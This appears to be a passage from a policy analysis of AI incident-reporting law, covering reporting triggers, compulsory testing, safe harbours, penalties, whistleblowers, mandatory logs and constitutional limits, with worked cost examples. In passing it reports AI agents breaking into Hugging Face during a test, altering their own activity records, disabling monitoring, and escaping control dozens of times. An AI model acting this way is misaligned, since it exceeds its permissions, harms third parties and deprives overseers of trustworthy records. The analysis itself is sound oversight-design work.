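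### A trigger set at credible evidence of a hazard

Under the three state laws, developers have to report most covered incidents only after someone has been hurt. A legislature could instead require a report once a developer has credible evidence that a model has a dangerous capability, has escaped its controls or has been stolen. US chemical companies have had a similar duty since 1977. The thousands of overdue reports they filed in the 1990s suggest that firms do hold such information, but also that a low reporting threshold alone won't make them share it.

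The law would need to name the capabilities that trigger reporting, so that a developer couldn't avoid reporting by arguing that a model on a secure server poses no material risk.

Earlier reports will include more false alarms. If developers ran 200 tests a year for these capabilities, one in ten gave an alarming result, and half of those results didn't hold up, officials would receive 20 reports, 10 of them mistaken. That seems tolerable in exchange for earlier warning.

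A more serious objection is that any list of capabilities will go out of date. OpenAI was already finishing a model like Mythos when Anthropic announced it, so a level of hacking skill can go from alarming to ordinary within months. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency revise the list by regulation and drop events that officials have come to understand. They would also set a wide trigger for brief reports and a narrow one for demanding reports.

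### Compulsory minimum testing

A duty to disclose only what a developer knows gives the developer a reason not to look for failures. The remedy is to require certain tests at set points, such as before staff start using a model and before its release, and to penalise developers that skip them. The evidence for this is indirect. The chemical reporting duty doesn't require tests, and nearly all the reports made under it come from companies large enough to afford testing.

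Tests take staff, computing power and time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI said its stricter security for training and evaluation had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told him that such requirements could protect large developers by burdening smaller ones. A legislature could exempt small models while still covering small companies with very capable ones, because the danger depends on the model. Fixed reporting dates would also help. Arnold and Llerena cite the view of evaluators such as METR that regular reporting gives developers less reason to rush an assessment just before a launch.

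The tests can be dangerous too. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of hacking skill with the usual safeguards switched off. A law that required more such tests could cause more such attacks, so it would also have to set standards for the test environment. Testing less would not remove the danger, because customers and people who steal a model could still discover what it can do.

A developer could also comply by running a weak test. An inspector reading the results would struggle to tell whether the model was harmless or the developer had made little effort to draw out its abilities, so someone outside the company needs to watch or repeat at least some of the tests.

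### Limits on using a report against its maker

A developer's report may amount to an admission that a victim's lawyer can use in court. The chemical amnesty and Denmark's law on air traffic controllers both made reporting less risky and brought out large numbers of withheld reports, although each changed other things at the same time. GovAI recommends trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

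The difficulty is that a company's protection can come at its victims' expense. Lawmakers have three main options.

Immunity frees the reporter from both fines and damages. A reduced penalty lowers or waives the fine, but victims can still sue. If the report can't be used as evidence, the reporter is still liable for both, but the authority and the victims have to prove their case from other evidence.

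US law already has examples of the third option. To encourage states to identify dangerous roads, Congress barred people from using the resulting safety data in lawsuits over accidents. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the US Supreme Court upheld that law but held that it did not protect accident reports that a sheriff had collected and kept for police purposes. The 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure similarly keeps a company's report, and any documents it created solely to prepare the report, out of court, but leaves its ordinary records available.

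Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has stolen data from another company. The fine is 40 and the victim's losses are 60. If the developer stays silent, there is a 30% chance that someone finds out and the developer has to pay both amounts plus a penalty of 50 for its silence, so silence costs it 45 on average. Suppose also that without the report, the authority and the victim each have a 60% chance of proving their case.

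| Protection | Average cost of reporting | Does the developer report? | Victim's average compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | No | 18 |
| Immunity from the fine and damages | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Fine waived | 60 | No | 18 |
| No use of the report as evidence | 60 | No | 18 |
| Fine waived and no use of the report | 36 | Yes | 36 |

Immunity leads the developer to report a break-in but leaves the victim with less money than silence would. Combining the two weaker protections also leads the developer to report, and it doubles the victim's average compensation, because a weaker claim against a known culprit is worth more than a strong claim that the victim will probably never discover. The combination preserves most of the developer's incentive to prevent break-ins, since a break-in costs the developer 36 instead of 45, compared with nothing under immunity.

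This result depends on the numbers. If good logs gave the victim a 90% chance of winning without the report, reporting would cost the developer 54 even with the fine waived, and it would stay silent again. If the state responded by raising the chance of discovery to 40%, silence would cost 60, so the developer would report and the victim would receive 54 on average. Stronger outside detection therefore lets a legislature protect developers that report without denying victims compensation.

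Victims also need to know that they have a claim. They won't learn this from a confidential report to an agency, so the law should require a separate warning to anyone whose systems an AI agent has entered, and should leave that warning without legal protection.

The conflict is milder for a hazard that hasn't hurt anyone, because nobody needs compensation yet. But suppose a developer reports in March that its model can help someone make a weapon, releases it unchanged in June, and a buyer uses it to kill people in August. The protection should cover the March report but not the June decision to release the model, so that the victims' families could use the test results and release records to show what the developer knew. Otherwise, a developer could gain protection by reporting a danger and then ignoring it.

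Some lawyers might want a wider bar covering any evidence that investigators found because of the report. Prosecutors in the United States face this rule when they compel a witness to testify, and they must show that their evidence came from an independent source. Such a rule would give close to full immunity to a developer that holds nearly all the evidence.

### Penalties for knowing silence

Limits on how a report can be used make reporting less risky, but a developer may still choose not to report. Under the Defense Department's voluntary programme, contractors eventually made fewer than ten reports a year. But the evidence that penalties increase reporting is weaker than it looks, because no study separates the effect of the penalties threatened under the contractor rule from the effects of everything else that changed.

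In the earlier example of a lawful hazard, a protected report cost the developer 25 and the chance of discovery was 20%, so the penalty for silence would have to exceed 125 before the developer gained by reporting. For a company with billions in revenue, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is unlikely to be enough. A fine set as a percentage of turnover, as in the EU, adjusts to the size of the company but would be small for a start-up with a powerful model and hardly any sales. For voluntary schemes, IAPS describes a deposit that developers pay in advance and get back in stages if they take part in good faith. A compulsory deposit could give a start-up that has raised a lot of money but earned little more to lose by staying silent.

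Heavy penalties for failing to report known problems make it riskier for a company to know about them, which gives it a reason to skip tests. A legislature can offset this by penalising skipped tests at least as heavily, provided inspectors are as likely to notice a skipped test as an unreported problem. It should also limit the penalty for not reporting to managers who knew the relevant facts, because if an honest mistake about an ambiguous result could ruin the company, its lawyers would report everything.

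### Independent routes to discovery

The best-supported change is to make it more likely that someone outside the company will reveal the problem. Recent inspections led more companies to disclose environmental violations, and most cartel members confessed only after officials had begun to investigate. In 2026 Hugging Face and two independent researchers exposed the best-known AI incidents before OpenAI mentioned them publicly.

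Employees are the obvious people to report AI failures. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that they can now tell the authorities if they believe a developer has failed to report a critical safety incident. But that right applies only to events that meet the law's definition of an incident, and the law protects reports of danger only when they come from a few safety staff. A better law would protect anyone who reports a dangerous capability, including contractors and outside evaluators, and would override confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports.

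Victims need a way to identify the developer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, and GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing agents. An authority could, for example, send every developer the network addresses involved in an attack and require each to search its logs for them. California's emergency office may already review incident reports from the public, so victims can report attacks there.

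Outside evaluators can see hazards before anyone is harmed. They will find it easier to speak if the law guarantees their access and the developer can't replace them with someone more agreeable. Giving more people access is a security risk, since any of them could leak a model's weights or a dangerous method.

A developer could respond by telling fewer people about a problem. In the earlier example, ten employees who knew about a problem had a combined 40% chance of exposing it, but with only three, the chance falls to 14%. The law can limit this by requiring developers to send certain results to the board and an evaluator. Secrecy also hurts the developer, because engineers who don't know about a problem can't help fix it.

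### Records that developers must keep and hand over

Lawyers can withhold an investigation's conclusions from the authorities, but not the ordinary records those conclusions are based on. Card-industry rules already require companies to share the findings of an investigation into stolen card data. An AI law could similarly require developers to keep network logs, agents' transcripts, monitoring alerts and test results, and to send the relevant ones to the authority after any unauthorised connection.

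Arnold and Llerena list questions about the Hugging Face attack that public information had not answered as of July, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice. A developer could answer most of these with the environment's settings, the agents' instructions and the times of its alerts, without asking its lawyers for an opinion.

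Storing all this costs money and creates an attractive target for hackers. Some transcripts will also contain customers' private information, which the authority should receive only if it needs it.

But such records can be false. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents altered the records of what they had done. Developers would have to send copies to a separate system that their agents could not change. Even accurate records help only if someone examines them. The car regulator twice declined to investigate GM despite having some of the relevant data.

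### One finding under three regimes

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model in June. In March, a biologist on its staff asks the model a few questions and suspects that it could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. A proper trial would take six weeks and confirm her suspicion. The capability is lawful, so the only fines are for breaking the disclosure duty.

As before, a developer that reports loses 40 through delays and bad publicity, or 25 with a use limit, and the penalty for silence is 50. The chance of discovery is 20% under the first two regimes. The third regime adds an outside evaluator who watches the trial, which raises the chance of discovery to 60% if the developer hides the result. If the developer skips the trial, the authority has a 90% chance of noticing, and the penalty is also 50.

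| | SB 53 as it stands | Contractor-style duty | The same duty with compulsory testing and use limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer run the trial? | Only if its own framework promises one | Only if due diligence requires it | Yes |
| Must it report the result to the state at once? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of skipping the trial | 0 | About 0 | 45 |
| Cost of running it and staying silent | 0 | 10 | 30 |
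| Cost of running it and reporting | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Cheapest choice | Skip the trial or stay silent | Skip the trial | Run the trial and report |

Under SB 53, the developer can ignore the biologist's suspicion and save six weeks, unless its published framework says it will investigate. If it does run the trial, the result isn't a critical safety incident, and the developer can omit it from the next quarterly summary, which covers only internal use. The developer would gain nothing by volunteering the result.

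The release in June changes this, because the developer must then publish a summary of its risk assessments and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer could avoid publishing the summary by keeping the model for internal use, or avoid having alarming results to publish by never running the trial. Publication also depends on enforcement. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group alleges OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control.

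A contractor-style duty would require due diligence in looking for hazards. The biologist's suspicion is not yet credible evidence, so the developer has to check it but can choose how, and it gains by choosing a quick, inconclusive check. If it runs the full trial and a senior manager sees the result, it must promptly report in writing and cooperate with investigators, though its lawyers can keep their interview notes private. The duty has no fixed deadline, so the developer might still gain by repeating the trial until after the launch. The main threat behind the real contractor rule is the loss of government business, which would matter much less to a company that sells mainly to the public.

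Under the third regime, the developer must run the trial even if no one suspects a problem, and must send the results to the authority by a fixed date. A developer that neither tested nor reported would save 25 but expect to lose 45. If the developer hid the result, the evaluator might reveal it. After reporting, the developer can still release the model, but it remains liable for any harm that follows, and victims can use the trial's records.

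A protected report is worthwhile here only because the evaluator raises the chance of discovery. If the developer ran the trial alone and that chance stayed at 20%, the expected loss from silence would be only 10, which is less than the loss from even a protected report.

A developer could still evade the duty by putting little effort into the trial. If the evaluator had only a 30% chance of noticing, and the penalty was again 50, the developer would lose 15 on average, less than the 25 it would lose by reporting honestly. The evaluator would have to notice more than half the time for honest reporting to be the developer's better option.

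### What reformers proposed in 2026

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it had supported only after the governor signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

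OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the German wiki, which anyone could edit, or agents that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring, and it would not cover a biology test. The request is mainly about monitoring for incidents, so it would help officials only if the law also required developers to report what they found.

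Arnold and Llerena go further and would require developers to report stolen models and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, as well as unexpected results, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, more information about unreleased models, and powers for agencies to investigate. To reduce the burden, they suggest that developers could send a short notice during an emergency and the details afterwards. They would also let developers combine and anonymise some reports, so that the state does not punish a company for finding a problem.

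California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on 18 September. The order asked officials for recommendations by 16 November on whether the state could widen the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. It did not itself change what developers must report. It also asked about placing independent verifiers inside developers' laboratories, having them check risk assessments, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the kill switch had been part of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

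The order's wider definition would probably capture most of the year's incidents. It would still leave out a private test result and a theft of weights by human hackers, because the developer hasn't lost control of the model's behaviour in either case. The order doesn't require information about use limits.

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them as minimum standards set by the state, independent testing during training, development and deployment, and wider incident reporting. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit AI systems that design their own successors. The legislature would have to enact most of these proposals. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges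 January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly after taking office in January.

The Carnegie Endowment's November report, *Trust but Verify*, is mainly about carrying out the existing law. In it, Scott Singer and colleagues count the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. They also say the state must ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents.

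GovAI's September brief comes closest to combining the six changes. It recommends safe harbours, better tracing, compulsory reports of near misses and of incidents during training and internal use, rules specifying the data that developers must preserve, and independent investigations of the most serious cases. It also recommends that officials check that developers carry out their plans to fix the failures.

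### Too many reports

Wider triggers and heavier penalties could bury serious reports among trivial ones. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this problem for banks in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In the model, a bank judges how suspicious each of its customers' transactions is. The government can't investigate every transaction, so it relies on the bank's reports to decide which ones to investigate. It fines the bank for not reporting a transaction that turns out to be money laundering.

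Suppose a report costs the bank $100. If the fine for failing to report a criminal transaction is $10,000, the bank should report any transaction with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. If the fine is $1 million, it should report anything above 0.01%, which could be nearly everything. If 10 of 1,000 transactions are criminal and investigators have time for 50, a selective bank might report 50 that include nine of the criminal ones, and investigators would find all nine. If the bank reports all 1,000, investigators choosing at random would find half of one on average. The government gets more reports but no longer learns which ones the bank thinks matter. Takáts suggests smaller fines, or a fee for each report.

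A bank loses little by reporting a customer, but an AI developer that reports its own model risks delay and embarrassment. That risk discourages trivial reports, as a fee would. There are also only a few frontier developers to file reports. The contractor rule, which also makes companies report themselves, brought the General Services Administration just 59 reports in three and a half years.

Limits on how reports can be used against a company would weaken the deterrent to filing trivial ones, so the risk of too many reports grows as protection improves. OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, which suggests how quickly a broad trigger could generate paperwork. Companies could cover minor cases in a regular summary and send immediate reports only when an incident reached an outside system or revealed a listed capability. Officials could then ask for details of any case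 that interested them.

### Leaks of dangerous or secret information

A full report on how a model helped someone make a virus would itself be dangerous, and governments can't guarantee that they would keep it secure. In January 2024 hackers broke into an online system where US chemical plants had submitted assessments of their own security weaknesses. The agency that ran the system found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data, but could not rule out that they had seen some.

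The authority needs to know what the model can do, how the developer tested it, who has access and what the developer plans to do next. It rarely needs to know how the developer built the model. Officials with the right clearance could inspect the rest on the developer's premises.

Disclosure also puts commercial secrets at risk, because people move between government and industry. Three contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved, one to California's emergency office, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. Such moves give agencies expertise but call for strict rules on what departing officials may reveal. If the state promises to protect a trade secret and then publishes it, it may also owe the company compensation under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a US Supreme Court ruling on pesticide data.

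Too much secrecy would defeat the purpose of disclosure. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the companies that use the software need a warning. Arnold and Llerena would let the government alert them, and criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about models in internal use. The authority could first give the software's maker time to repair the flaw, then publish the warning without naming the AI developer.

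### Constitutional challenges

A US developer could argue that a reporting law violates its right to free speech by forcing it to speak. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld an order blocking a state requirement that online businesses assess and report how their services might harm children. Even though the reports were for the state and not the public, the court held that the law compelled speech because it made companies give opinions on a contested subject. The court also objected that the law pressured companies to restrict what children could read.

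That reasoning threatens some AI duties more than others. A company that must state whether its model poses a "catastrophic risk" is giving an opinion, whereas logs and the number of volunteers who completed a task are facts, and courts have generally been more willing to uphold compelled disclosure of facts. A duty to report opinions could still survive the challenge, since chemical companies and carmakers have long had to report their views of a product's danger, but a legislature takes less of a risk if it relies on records.

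Self-incrimination is a smaller obstacle. US companies can't claim the constitutional right against it, although individuals can, so a duty on the company is legally safer than one that requires a named engineer to describe her own crime. Some disclosure duties on individuals are also allowed. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the US Supreme Court upheld a hit-and-run law that required drivers to stop and give their names.

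Placing verifiers inside laboratories could also be challenged as an unconstitutional search. The Supreme Court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that hotels must have a chance to contest an official demand for their guest records before facing a penalty. A similar right would make an AI inspection law easier to defend, though it would cause some delay.

### Agencies that cannot act on what they receive

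Even an early and honest report may sit unread. The EPA took until 2025 to clear a backlog of more than 3,000 reports about chemical risks, and it has far more experience with toxicology than any state emergency office has with AI. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and wants it to advise senior officials directly. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead on national security because states often lack the staff and authority. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to federal officials. The EU can share confidential information with foreign regulators that sign an agreement to protect it.

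A legislature could start with a few capabilities and the largest developers, rather than delay the wider trigger until the agency has hired people to read the reports. During such a delay, the agency would receive no reports, so it would learn nothing and have trouble justifying a larger budget.

SB 53 does not let the emergency office stop a release, which limits how useful expertise there can be. The shutdown authority in the November recommendations would fill that gap, but it would also make developers more afraid to report. If a developer thought a report had a 10% chance of leading to a shutdown that would cost it 200, the expected cost of a protected report would rise from 25 to 45. In the third regime above, where silence cost 30, the developer would stop reporting.

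Limits on how the state may use a report can't remove this drawback, because the state needs to act on the report to prevent harm. It could reduce the drawback by letting a developer that reports promptly propose its own containment plan, and by ordering a shutdown only if the plan is inadequate or there is no time to consider one. The state would not offer this option to a developer that hid the danger.
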